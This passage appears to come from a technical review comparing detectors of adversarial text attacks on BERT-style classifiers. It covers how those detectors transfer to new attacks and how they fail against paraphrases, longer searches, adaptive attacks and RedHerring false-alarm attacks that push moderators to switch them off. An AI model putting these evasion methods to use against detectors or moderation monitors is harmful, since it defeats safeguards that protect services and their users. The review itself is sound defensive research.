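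They expect clean texts to survive masking because the least natural tokens in ordinary sentences are mostly names, rare terms and connecting words, which rarely carry the core meaning. This is plausible for reviews but less obvious for news, where the name of an athlete or company may decide the topic, although RTD-Guard also did well on AG-News. Short texts are a bigger concern. The tests covered IMDB, Yelp and AG-News, with median lengths of 161, 152 and 44 words. Masking five tokens in a typical 16-word sentence from SST-2 would remove almost a third of it and could easily change the prediction even if nobody had tampered with the sentence. A service that handles short texts should probably mask fewer tokens.

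### The score and the threshold

Zhu and colleagues square the difference to amplify large shifts. This has no effect on a detector with a single threshold, because a squared difference above 0.09 is the same condition as a difference above 0.3 in either direction.

RTD-Guard ignores the direction of the change in confidence, so it flags a text if masking raises confidence in the predicted class from 0.55 to 0.90. But such a rise means the masked words were lowering confidence in the prediction, whereas an attacker's words should raise it. FGWS counts only falls in confidence, and the same rule would probably prevent some of RTD-Guard's false alarms on clean texts that are hard for the victim model to classify.

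The threshold can also miss texts whose predicted class changes. In a two-class task, a fall in the originally predicted class's probability from 0.60 to 0.40 changes the prediction but gives a score of only 0.04.

A threshold of 0.09 won't suit every victim model. All of Zhu and colleagues' tests used BERT, which tends to give very high confidence scores. RTD-Guard could have the same trouble as GradMask with models with more moderate scores. A defender should therefore set the threshold using clean texts from the service being protected.

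### Other ways to neutralise a word

Zhu and colleagues compared masking with three other edits to the same five tokens. They replaced the tokens with BERT's token for unknown words, deleted them, or replaced them with plausible tokens from ELECTRA's generator. The table gives AUC on AG-News with BERT as the victim model.

| Edit | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
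| Unknown-word token | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Deletion | 97.6 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Generated replacement | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 97.2 |

They conclude that detection depends on finding the right tokens and hardly at all on how the detector neutralises them. The table supports the claim about neutralising, at least for BERT and news items. It can't show that finding the right tokens matters, because every row uses the same tokens. A row with five random tokens would have tested this directly.

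The small differences are useful to anyone who doesn't know what model a service runs. BERT learned from texts with masked tokens that a mask token stands for a missing word. Other models may have a different mask token or none. An online service that accepts plain text might convert a typed "[MASK]" into its own mask token, strip the brackets, or treat it as the ordinary word "mask". In the last case, RTD-Guard would insert that word up to five times, which could make the service more likely to label a news item as health news, for example.

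RTD-Guard can also mask only part of a word. In the police example it left the last three letters of "leiter", and an unknown service might treat the marker and those letters as one strange word. The unknown-word token has the same drawbacks because it is also a special token that a service may not recognise.

Deleting words avoids the problems with the mask token, because the service receives only ordinary text. Deletion lowered AUC by only 0.8 to 1.3 points, and it works with any service. TextDefense, which deletes words, detected attacks on three online sentiment classifiers, which is some evidence that deletion works outside the laboratory. Generated replacements lowered AUC even less, by about half a point on average, and keep the sentence readable, but the defender also has to run the generator. For an unknown service, either option seems safer than the mask token. A defender who prefers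 masking can insert the mask token into a few clean texts and see whether the confidence scores change.

### The size of the discriminator

ELECTRA comes in three sizes, with 14 million, 110 million and 335 million parameters. The table gives RTD-Guard's TPR10 with each size, averaged over the four attacks. The last column gives the total time for 2,444 news items, excluding the two queries to the victim model.

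| Discriminator | AG-News | IMDB | Yelp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (14M) | 94.1% | 95.1% | 98.0% | 11.0 seconds |
| Base (110M) | 97.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 15.3 seconds |
| Large (335M) | 98.4% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 17.5 seconds |

Zhu and colleagues report that larger models do better across all attacks and datasets, but most of the improvement comes from going from small to base, and on Yelp the large model was no better than the base model. The small model's main weakness was BAE on AG-News, where it caught 90.9% of adversarial examples, compared with 97.1% for base and 98.1% for large. This makes sense because BAE's replacements fit their context well, so recognising them takes more knowledge of language.

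On a graphics card, the large model took about 7 milliseconds per text, only 1.6 times as long as the small model, though it has 24 times as many parameters. A company with such a card has little reason to choose the small model. On a weaker machine, the base model looks like the best compromise.

### What the defender has to supply instead

These detectors avoid the three costly requirements by relying on other things, which the table lists.

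| Detector | Queries per text | Output needed from the victim model | Outside resources | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity scoring | 0 | None | A general language model | Threshold |
| FGWS | 2 | Confidence scores | Word frequencies from the training set, WordNet, GloVe | Rarity cutoff, threshold |
| RTD-Guard | 2 | Confidence scores | An ELECTRA discriminator | Number of masked tokens, threshold |

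A defender using FGWS or RTD-Guard can send both queries at the same time, so the check adds little delay beyond the computation on the defender's own machine.

All three detectors depend on language-specific outside resources. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that RTD-Guard needs a discriminator trained on the language of the input and may fail on multilingual text. The other two detectors have the same limit, since WordNet covers English and GPT-2 learned mostly from English text. RTD-Guard may be the hardest to adapt to other languages, because most published discriminators of the kind it uses belong to the ELECTRA family, whereas ordinary language models and word counts are available for many languages.

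FGWS and RTD-Guard need confidence scores, so they don't work with services that return only a hard label, but a defender could adapt them by flagging a text whenever the edit changes the predicted class. The results of Mozes and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many fewer attacks FGWS would catch this way. PWWS had reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews from about 93.4% to 41.0%, and rewriting the attacked reviews with FGWS raised it to 75.4%. The edit therefore restored the correct label for about two thirds of the successful attacks, whereas FGWS with confidence scores caught 76.4% of them. A detector based on labels alone also has no threshold to adjust, so the defender would have to accept whatever false positive rate it produced.

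## How well detectors carry over to other attacks

Published experiments give only limited support to the claim that training a detector on known attacks leaves it unprepared for new ones. The claim is a common argument for detectors like RTD-Guard, which need no adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues write that trained detectors often struggle with unseen attacks, but they don't test this. Nguyen-Son and colleagues call trained detectors sensitive to new attacks, and Tuck and Verma cite WDR as an example of overfitting to particular attacks.

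Some experiments that test detectors on a new attack also change the dataset and the victim model, so a lower score could have several causes. A new attack may also be harder for every detector, whatever its training. The fairest comparison uses the same test texts throughout and varies only the detector's training data.

### WDR on new attacks

Mosca and colleagues trained WDR, which measures how the victim model reacts when each word is removed, on PWWS attacks against a DistilBERT classifier of IMDb reviews. They then applied it to other attacks and datasets without retraining. The table shows results with DistilBERT as the victim model. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the tests used equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. It gives ranges because F1 could be either the score for adversarial texts alone or an average over both classes.

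| Test texts | F1 | Adversarial examples caught | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS (as in training) | 92.1 | 94.2% | 10% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3% | 9% |
| IMDb, IGA | 88.5 | 95.5% | 18–20% |
| IMDb, BAE | 88.0 | 96.3% | 20–23% |
| AG-News, PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1% | 10% |
| AG-News, BAE | 81.0 | 95.4% | 33–40% |
| Short reviews, PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1% | 36–45% |
| Short reviews, BAE | 68.5 | 82.2% | 44–58% |

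On IMDb, WDR caught a larger share of the adversarial texts from each unfamiliar attack than of those from PWWS. F1 still fell for IGA and BAE because false alarms roughly doubled. A false alarm is a clean text flagged as adversarial, and the choice of attack can't change how the detector scores a clean text, so these tests must have used different clean texts.

The likely reason is how the researchers built the test sets. Nguyen-Son and colleagues, who repeated these experiments, paired each adversarial example with its original, so the clean half of the test contains only texts that the attack altered successfully. BAE fails much more often than TextFooler, and a weak attack tends to succeed on texts whose predicted class changes easily. WDR can mistake these texts for adversarial ones even before the attack alters them. In a real service, the clean texts don't depend on the attacker's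 method, so BAE would probably do less harm than the F1 scores suggest.

VoteTRANS shows the same effect on AG-News. Its F1 was 9.5 points lower against BAE than against PWWS, and its implied false positive rate rose from about 7% to more than 20%. Training on the wrong attack can't explain this, because VoteTRANS needs no training. On IMDb, however, VoteTRANS did slightly better against BAE than against PWWS, so WDR seems more likely than VoteTRANS to wrongly flag fragile clean reviews.

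WDR's F1 score of 68.5 for BAE on short reviews reflects two changes. Moving from IMDb to short reviews while keeping PWWS lowered the score by 18.0 points, and switching from PWWS to BAE lowered it by another 5.6. Mosca and colleagues explain that in a short text, a few ordinary words may matter as much to the prediction as an attacker's replacements do. VoteTRANS also lost 13.1 points between IMDb and short reviews, so the texts themselves account for much of the difficulty. Training WDR on short reviews might have helped, but Mosca and colleagues didn't try this.

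Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how much WDR depends on the attack used to train it. They trained it separately on three attacks and tested each version on a fourth, PWWS, against a convolutional network that classifies news. F1 was 95.4 after training on TextFooler, 94.1 after IGA and 88.7 after BAE. The version trained on BAE still caught 82.0% of the adversarial examples, compared with 95.2% for the version trained on TextFooler, and both had false positive rates of about 4%.

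### WDR on other datasets and victim models

Mosca and colleagues also trained a second version of WDR on PWWS attacks against AG-News. Against PWWS on AG-News, this version scored 93.6 and the one trained on IMDb scored 93.1. On IMDb, the AG-News version scored 91.4 and the IMDb version 92.1. Training on the other dataset lowered the score by less than a point in both cases, even though AG-News has four news topics and IMDb has two kinds of review.

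Changing the dataset lowers a detector's score more when the attack changes too. Against BAE on AG-News, the version trained on AG-News scored 86.4 and the one trained on IMDb scored 81.0, though neither was trained on BAE examples. Testing one change at a time can therefore underestimate the loss a defender would see when several things change together.

A new victim model can be a bigger problem than a new attack. The IMDb version of WDR scored 92.4 when the victim was BERT, which is closely related to DistilBERT. It scored 84.3 with a convolutional network and 84.1 with an LSTM, about twice the drop it had with the BAE attack. The LSTM result was also unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of ±8.5 points for the share of attacks caught over 30 random choices of training data.

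Part of this loss probably comes from the LSTM itself, because FGWS also did worse on it, with an F1 of 80.0 compared with 89.5 on DistilBERT. But detectors don't always do poorly on older networks. The AG-News version of WDR scored 94.0 with an LSTM and 91.1 with a convolutional network.

When WDR was tested on PWWS attacks against the convolutional network, training on the right victim model helped more than training on the right attack. The version trained on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT scored 91.1, while the version that Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained on TextFooler attacks against the convolutional network scored 95.4.

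### GPS, TextShield and sharpness-based detection

Tuck and Verma tested how well three detectors carry over to other attacks: sharpness-based detection, their own version of TextShield, and GPS, which tracks how the victim model's features shift when words are masked. After training on DeepWordBug's misspellings, GPS had an F1 of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, a detector that flagged every text would score 0.667.

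Tuck and Verma compare each detector's score on the attack it was trained on with its score on a new one. A lower score on the new attack can mean that the detector transfers poorly or that the new attack is harder to detect. The table groups their F1 scores by test attack instead, so each column compares detectors trained on different data against the same attack.

| Detector and training attack | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack | Tested on DeepWordBug |
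|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| GPS, BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| GPS, DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.649 | 0.943 |
| TextShield, TextFooler | 0.841 | 0.794 | 0.799 |
| TextShield, BERT-Attack | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.815 |
| TextShield, DeepWordBug | 0.816 | 0.729 | 0.831 |
| Sharpness-based, any of the three | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.835–0.836 |

GPS trained on TextFooler detects BERT-Attack almost as well as GPS trained on BERT-Attack itself, with an F1 of 0.839 compared with 0.844. The TextFooler-trained detector scores 0.904 on TextFooler, so almost all of its drop on BERT-Attack comes from that attack being harder to detect.

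Detectors trained on misspellings transfer poorly to BERT-Attack. GPS scores 0.195 lower than when trained on BERT-Attack itself, and TextShield 0.078 lower. For other pairs of attacks, the drop is at most 0.081 for GPS and 0.032 for TextShield. TextShield does slightly better on TextFooler when trained on BERT-Attack than when trained on TextFooler. This fits the strong results in the TextShield paper, which mostly excluded the tested attack from training.

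Tuck and Verma attribute GPS's failure to training on DeepWordBug, the weakest attack, since transfer from weak to strong attacks is limited. This doesn't explain why training on DeepWordBug worked as well against TextFooler as training on BERT-Attack did. A likelier cause is the difference in how the attacks change text. DeepWordBug's misspellings produce strings that the victim model has rarely seen, whereas BERT-Attack picks words that fit the context. A detector trained only on misspellings may become tuned to larger disturbances than BERT-Attack causes. If so, adding some word substitutions to the training data should help.

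Sharpness-based detection is steady across attacks because it learns little from them beyond a threshold and a few settings. However, that threshold makes it perform worse when the dataset changes. Its F1 on IMDb was 0.886 when calibrated on IMDb but 0.755 when calibrated on Yelp. Its F1 on Yelp fell from 0.913 to 0.765 when it was calibrated on IMDb instead of Yelp. In the same comparisons, GPS lost less than 0.03 each time, while TextShield lost 0.016 on IMDb and gained 0.010 on Yelp.

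A change of victim model also hurt sharpness-based detection most. On DeBERTa, it scored 0.841 with settings chosen for that model and 0.758 with those chosen for RoBERTa. The corresponding scores for GPS were 0.852 and 0.827. Attacks on RoBERTa were easier for GPS to detect. It scored 0.886 there when trained on RoBERTa and 0.880 when trained on DeBERTa, both above its 0.852 on DeBERTa. Tuck and Verma suggest that the rise from 0.852 to 0.880 came from richer training signals in DeBERTa, the larger model, but training on RoBERTa gave the higher score.

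The weakness of sharpness-based detection may be easy to fix. The loss can rise by different amounts in different models and datasets, so a threshold that suits one setting may be wrong for another. A defender could reset the threshold using clean texts from the new setting. Tuck and Verma kept the threshold fixed, so their results don't show how well resetting it would work.

### VoteTRANS with the wrong attack program

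VoteTRANS takes its word replacements from an attack program, which may not be the one the attacker uses. Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared using the attacker's program with using PWWS, with RoBERTa as the support model throughout. The table shows F1 with DistilBERT as the victim model.

| Texts and attack | Matching program | PWWS program |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, TextFooler | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| IMDb, IGA | 95.8 | 95.9 |
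| IMDb, BAE | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| AG-News, TextFooler | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| AG-News, IGA | 96.5 | 93.2 |
| AG-News, BAE | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Short reviews, IGA | 86.9 | 80.5 |
| Short reviews, BAE | 79.1 | 65.5 |

Using the wrong program makes VoteTRANS considerably worse at detecting attacks on short reviews but hardly affects it on long ones. With BAE on short reviews, the share of adversarial examples it caught fell from 80.8% to 60.8%. A long review gives VoteTRANS many words to replace, so it can succeed even if the program offers poor replacements for some of them.

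The support model reduces some of the effect of the mismatch. Nguyen-Son and colleagues also tested VoteTRANS without it on PWWS attacks against a convolutional news classifier. F1 was 95.2 with the matching program and between 88.1 and 94.6 with eleven others. The exception was Checklist, which changes names, places and numbers. With it, VoteTRANS caught only 26.4% of attacks.

Adding RoBERTa raised that share to 74.0%. Changing a name or number doesn't undo a synonym swap elsewhere in the text, so most of this gain probably came from disagreement between the two models. The choice of program may therefore matter less to a defender with a good second classifier.

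The program doesn't have to restore the original word, either, because damaging the attacker's word can be enough to break the attack. DeepWordBug only introduces misspellings, yet without a support model it reached an F1 of 94.2 against PWWS, close to the matching program's score.

### Learned and assumed dependence

A detector can depend on a particular kind of attack even if it never trains on one, because its design may assume something about how attackers change texts. A detector can also learn this dependence from the adversarial examples in its training data, as with GPS and misspellings. New training data can reduce learned dependence, but it does little for a detector whose design assumes the wrong kind of change.

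FGWS is the detector that most clearly depends on an assumption about the attack, because it looks for rare words. BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, which are often common words. In tests by Mosca and colleagues, switching the attack from PWWS to BAE reduced FGWS's F1 from 89.5 to 65.6 on IMDb, from 89.5 to 55.8 on AG-News and from 78.9 to 29.4 on short reviews.

WDR's main problem with BAE was false alarms, whereas FGWS's was missed attacks. The share FGWS caught fell from 82.7% to 50.2% on IMDb, and it caught only 18.5% on short reviews. Its scores on short reviews imply that it flagged about 7% of clean texts, so it flagged few texts of either kind but was still more likely to flag an adversarial text than a clean one. Nguyen-Son and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe F1 scores below 50 as worse than random guessing.

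The scores also exaggerate WDR's advantage, because FGWS used a much stricter threshold. On IMDb, the implied false positive rate was only 2–3% for FGWS, compared with at least 20% for WDR against BAE. But FGWS also caught far fewer BAE examples than PWWS examples on IMDb when Yoo and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 10%. They had tuned FGWS separately for each attack, so tuning on a different attack doesn't explain the gap.

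Perplexity scoring is weak against careful attacks, even though it uses no adversarial examples. On Yelp, Zhu and colleagues found that, at a 10% false positive rate, it caught 39.8% of TextFooler's adversarial examples, 17.8% of BAE's and 13.9% of TF-adj's.

WDR may miss new attacks because of its design as well as its training, since it assumes that a few words will have an unusually large effect on the prediction. Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could spread the effect over more words. Retraining might not help much if no word then stood out. WDR's design could still work for misspellings, which also have to affect the prediction. On a BERT news classifier, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 90.3 for WDR against DeepWordBug, a misspelling attack, compared with 97.1 against TextFooler. MLMD, which uses attacks only to choose a threshold, scored 94.0 against DeepWordBug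 and 98.5 against TextFooler, so misspellings seem harder for both detectors.

RTD-Guard assumes that an attack leaves tokens that look out of place, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions about the attacker's strategy. The assumption held for all four word-level attacks they tried. RTD-Guard caught at least 98% of BAE examples on each of three datasets, so it doesn't share FGWS's weakness. These tests don't show how it handles an attack that rewrites the whole sentence.

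### Paraphrases and texts rewritten by language models

A paraphrase can change every word and the order of the ideas while keeping the meaning. Zhu and colleagues left out sentence-level attacks because of their low success rates and poor similarity to the original, and Nguyen-Son and colleagues did so because these attacks make text less natural. Those objections were reasonable for older methods, but large language models can now rewrite a text fluently.

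Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, collected results on such attacks against classifiers of harmful posts. In one example, rewriting "I want to kill you" as "I would love to send you to heaven today" changed the label from hate to non-hate. Language models given a few examples fooled a hate-speech classifier in 90.7% of cases, while rephrasing fooled a BERT misinformation classifier in 15.7%. Because these results come from different tasks and methods, they don't give a typical success rate.

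Chai and colleagues argue that defences built for changes at one level, such as words, may fail at another. The GPS results support this for misspellings and word substitutions. For paraphrases, the effect probably depends on what a detector measures. FGWS, perplexity scoring and RTD-Guard would have little to detect in a fluent paraphrase made of common words. WDR, VoteTRANS and sharpness-based detection rely on the prediction being unstable, so they could still work if the attacker stopped at the first paraphrase that changed the label. None of the studies that introduced these detectors tested this.

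One possible response is to train on paraphrases. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a detector of malicious instructions on paraphrases written by a language model, and compares this with training on small changes to the text's feature vector. The paper calls these changes a crude substitute, because texts with the same meaning can have quite different features. Paraphrases are more realistic training data, but a detector could still learn to rely on the style of the model that wrote them.

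Chai and colleagues instead use paraphrases at the time of classification. A language model paraphrases each incoming text several times, the classifier scores the original and the paraphrases, and the system averages the scores. The method relies on the classifier handling most phrasings of the same meaning correctly, so that one misleading version has limited influence. It is meant to label text correctly rather than detect tampering, but a defender could also flag a text when the average disagrees with the original prediction. Such a detector wouldn't have to find any altered word, but it would need a language model and an additional query for every paraphrase. It could still raise false alarms on clean texts whose predicted class changes easily.

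## Attackers who search longer or know the detector

The attacks discussed so far ignore the detector and stop as soon as the victim model's label changes. This usually leaves the text near the decision boundary, where many detectors can detect it more easily. An attacker who expects a detector can keep searching until the victim model assigns high confidence to the wrong label. If the attacker can also test texts on the detector, they can search for one that fools both.

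### Searching past the decision boundary

RDE flags texts with unusual hidden features. Yin and colleagues found that it mostly caught adversarial examples for which the victim model's two most likely classes were close in probability, and often missed those with a wide gap. They concluded that RDE detected texts near the victim model's decision boundary rather than adversarial texts in general.

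To test this, they changed the stopping rule of four attacks so that each continued until the victim model had at least 90% confidence in the wrong class. They chose 90% because the average confidence then roughly matched that on clean texts. The table gives TPR10 for TextFooler attacks on BERT, first with the usual stopping rule and then with the 90% rule.

| Detector | SST-2 | AG-News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
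| Low confidence alone | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% |
| Perplexity scoring | 31.2% → 41.9% | 76.1% → 83.3% | 45.7% → 49.9% |
| FGWS | 62.9% → 61.8% | 83.0% → 84.8% | 67.1% → 72.2% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% |

The simple baseline in the first row flags a text when the victim model's confidence in its prediction is low. It needs no adversarial examples, no access to the model's internals and no queries beyond the original prediction, yet it did about as well as RDE against the ordinary attack. A detector can therefore score well against ordinary attacks by doing little more than recognising low confidence.

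RDE's F1 fell from 72.8 to 45.0 on SST-2 and from 79.2 to 44.6 on Yelp. The detector became much weaker but not useless. While flagging 10% of clean texts, it still caught about 32% of adversarial examples on SST-2, with an AUC of 81.5. Random guessing at the same rate would catch 10% of adversarial examples and have an F1 of about 17. Yin and colleagues call RDE's F1 scores worse than random guessing, which they put at 50, but this comparison is misleading because 50 is the F1 of a coin flip, which flags half of all clean texts.

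Perplexity scoring and FGWS held up better. Perplexity scoring doesn't use the victim model. FGWS uses the model's confidence, but it measures how far that confidence falls when rare words are replaced, so the confidence doesn't have to start low. A longer search also changes more words, which can make the attack easier for both detectors to catch. There were exceptions, such as BAE on SST-2, where FGWS's detection rate dropped from 37.6% to 20.4%.

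ADDMU, which combines random masking with dropout, was the most accurate detector in nearly every test. Yin and colleagues say it kept more than 90% of its performance, which is true of its AUC but not always of its detection rate. On SST-2, its detection rate fell from 73.3% to 50.5% against TextBugger, an attack that includes misspellings. Against TextFooler on SST-2, FGWS caught almost as many far-boundary examples as ADDMU did, with two queries instead of more than 100.

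The extra changes could have ruined the texts, so Yin and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well 50 examples from each of three attacks kept the original meaning. The average fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp, and a grammar checker found slightly more errors. Even with an average near 4, a minority of texts can have reversed meanings, as human judges found for many of the BAE examples on SST-2.

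A harder test than the 90% rule is also possible. On SST-2, the low-confidence baseline still had an AUC of 81.9, so far-boundary examples tended to have lower confidence than clean texts. A search that continued to 99% would hide the attack better, if the attacker could reach that threshold.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that adversarial text can be difficult to detect when the attack must reach a high confidence. They ran PWWS against a convolutional network that classifies news and raised the required confidence in steps. WDR and VoteTRANS had similar F1 scores up to a confidence of 60%, but at 90% WDR scored 25.0 and VoteTRANS 79.2. The attack produced only 19 adversarial examples at that level, so the exact scores are unreliable. On IMDB, where they had enough examples at every level, VoteTRANS's lead over WDR grew from 4.2 to 18.4 points as the required confidence rose.

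### RDE's smaller losses and its repair

Yoo and colleagues had already tested RDE, their own detector, against a longer search, and its performance appeared to fall much less. On IMDB with TextFooler, AUC fell from 97.7 to 94.7 when the victim model was BERT and from 98.6 to 92.9 when it was RoBERTa. Against RoBERTa, the longer search raised the attacker's average number of queries by only 26%, from 625 to 786.

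Yin and colleagues describe a more severe problem, but the two studies largely agree when compared on the same measure. In Yin and colleagues' tests with TextFooler, RDE lost 4.5 points of AUC on AG-News, 5.0 on SST-2 and 6.9 on Yelp. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because one study reports AUC and the other reports F1 at a fixed threshold. A defender has to pick a threshold, and on SST-2 the detection rate halved while AUC fell by only five points.

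Yoo and colleagues also tried to reverse the loss in detection performance. They took 80 adversarial examples from ordinary attacks that RDE had already detected and adjusted the victim model's weights to make its predictions on them as uncertain as possible. This moves such texts away from the regions that clean texts occupy. Against the longer TextFooler search, AUC rose from 94.7 to 95.6 with BERT and from 92.9 to 94.5 with RoBERTa, which recovers a little under a third of the loss. Against PWWS, the adjustment recovered about half of the loss with RoBERTa and nearly two thirds with BERT. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't fall.

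The repair removes two of RDE's advantages, because it requires adversarial examples and changes to the victim model. When attacks are rare, most flagged texts are clean, so someone would have to pick out the eighty adversarial examples by hand.

Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker who can read the model's weights could easily evade RDE by targeting its density score directly. They approximated such an attack by continuing the search until the victim model completely misclassified the text. The resulting texts evaded RDE but had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, so Yoo and colleagues argue that people or other detectors would notice them. An attack that used the density score itself might need fewer changes, so this test may overstate how much a text must be altered to evade RDE.

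### Attacks that must also fool the detector

Chai and colleagues argue that robustness tests should assume that attackers know the details of the detector. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its workings are public. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which PWWS had to fool both a convolutional network and its detector. The table shows the attack's success rate.

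| Detector | AG-News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| WDR | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| VoteTRANS | 0.4% | 4.3% |

These results are impressive, but the test was probably not very demanding. PWWS chooses the best synonym for each word and the order of replacement before it starts replacing words, so it isn't suited to trying other combinations when the detector flags a text. VoteTRANS also returns only a verdict, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. A genetic attack, which explores many combinations, would have been a harder test. Nguyen-Son and colleagues describe the test in a few sentences and don't explain how they adapted PWWS to the detectors.

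WDR's success here is compatible with its poor score at 90% confidence, because PWWS could rarely push the news classifier to that level. Confident misclassifications may easily evade WDR, but they can be hard for an attacker to find.

Wang and colleagues tested Randomized Substitution and Vote more broadly. They ran five attacks on a convolutional network trained on AG-News and let each attack target the detector as well as the network. Their detector replaces the label of any text it flags, and FGWS can do the same. The table gives the share of attacked texts that ended up with the correct label, rather than a detection rate.

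| Attack | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacker aware | Randomized Substitution and Vote, attacker unaware | Randomized Substitution and Vote, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Hard-label attack | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

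FGWS lost about 30 points on average. Wang and colleagues give two different baselines for TextFooler, but for the other four attacks, accuracy was only 5 to 9 points higher than with no detector. They suggest that the attacks used common words, which FGWS does not replace. FGWS can therefore withstand an attacker who searches longer and still fail against one who knows how it works.

Randomized Substitution and Vote lost only about one point on average. Wang and colleagues credit its randomness, since the detector replaces different words each time and the attacker can't easily tell which changes help. Randomness is probably not the whole explanation, because a vote over 25 copies averages out much of it. The attacker also needs a text that the victim model misclassifies even after the detector has replaced 60% of the eligible words with synonyms, which is harder than finding a single misclassified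 text.

In the bottom row, accuracy was higher when the attacker knew the detector, which suggests that the attacks made limited use of their access. Knowing the detector should never hurt an attacker, who could always send the same text as an unaware one. The difference is small enough to be chance. Still, these were existing attacks with a new target, and an attack designed for a randomised detector could test each promising text several times before settling on it. The test used five search methods, which made it more demanding than Nguyen-Son and colleagues' test of VoteTRANS, but it too covered only a convolutional network.

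### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker can also try to make a detector look unreliable. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that makes the detector flag a text that the victim model still classifies correctly. If moderators keep checking flagged posts and finding nothing wrong, they may stop trusting the detector, and the company may switch it off. A spammer could then return to ordinary attacks.

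RedHerring adds words that BERT suggests, and it needs only the labels and confidence scores from the victim model and the detector. In one film review, changing "without stickiness" to "without any stickiness" was enough to trigger WDR.

Rusert tested WDR, FGWS and UAPAD, which shifts a text's word vectors by a precomputed amount. The table shows the share of texts flagged before and after the attack, calculated from the detectors' accuracy and averaged over three victim models.

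| Detector | AG-News | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes (short reviews) | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 13% → 39% | 14% → 34% | 34% → 88% | 37% → 92% |
| FGWS | 17% → 65% | 11% → 82% | 16% → 86% | 26% → 85% |
| UAPAD | 13% → 58% | 23% → 44% | 25% → 74% | 33% → 74% |

Across the four datasets, detection accuracy fell by an average of 62.3 points for FGWS, 39.0 for UAPAD and 38.7 for WDR. The victim models' accuracy rose slightly, because the attack rejects changes that would cause a wrong label. Rusert also lists false positive rates, but most of them equal the drop in accuracy and so omit the false alarms the detector raised before the attack. For example, with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, as the victim model, FGWS flagged 68.5% of the altered news items, but the listed rate is 50.4%.

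Short texts were the most vulnerable, probably because adding one word changes a sentence more than it changes a long review. But WDR also flagged more than a third of unaltered short texts, so moderators would have had reason to distrust it even without an attack.

A small human study supports the idea that RedHerring undermines trust. Three people saw each text with the victim model's label and the detector's verdict, and decided whether an attack had taken place. Their majority view agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, compared with 67% of PWWS texts and 87% of unaltered ones. The study used only 40 texts of each kind, and the three people often disagreed.

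Retraining did little to stop the attack. After Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring texts and attacked it again, WDR still flagged more than 80% of the new texts on Rotten Tomatoes. A second defence, which overrides the detector and clears a text whenever the victim model's confidence exceeds a cutoff, worked much better. With a cutoff of about 90% on AG-News, the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS correctly left unflagged rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of ordinary PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

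This defence has a serious flaw, because far-boundary examples are the attacks on which the victim model is confident. A 90% cutoff would clear nearly all the far-boundary examples that Yin and colleagues made for SST-2, AG-News and Yelp, regardless of the detector's result. Reducing false alarms this way would therefore help an attacker who searches a little longer.

### How a detector's resources affect evasion

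Access to the victim model's internals doesn't by itself make a detector hard to evade. RDE uses hidden features that an outside attacker can't see, but the longer search weakened it using only the victim model's confidence scores. The attacker doesn't need to see the features because making the model more confident in the wrong class also tends to move the text's features toward that class.

Extra queries seem to help more if the detector uses them to change the text substantially. An adversarial example has to survive many such changes to get past ADDMU or Randomized Substitution and Vote. Yin and colleagues also found that RDE generally did better, especially on far-boundary examples, when they averaged its score over randomly masked copies of the text. WDR uses many queries too, but it removes only one word at a time, and a confident wrong prediction can stay the same whichever word is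 removed. WDR's queries also gave little protection from RedHerring on short texts.

Building a detector from public resources makes it easier to run, but also lets an attacker copy it. FGWS relies on public lists of synonyms and on word counts that an attacker could estimate, and RTD-Guard relies on a published ELECTRA model. An attacker could largely predict which words either detector would replace or mask, and would have to query the service only to see how its confidence changes. Copying WDR would take more work, because the attacker would have to train a similar classifier or learn from the detector's verdicts.

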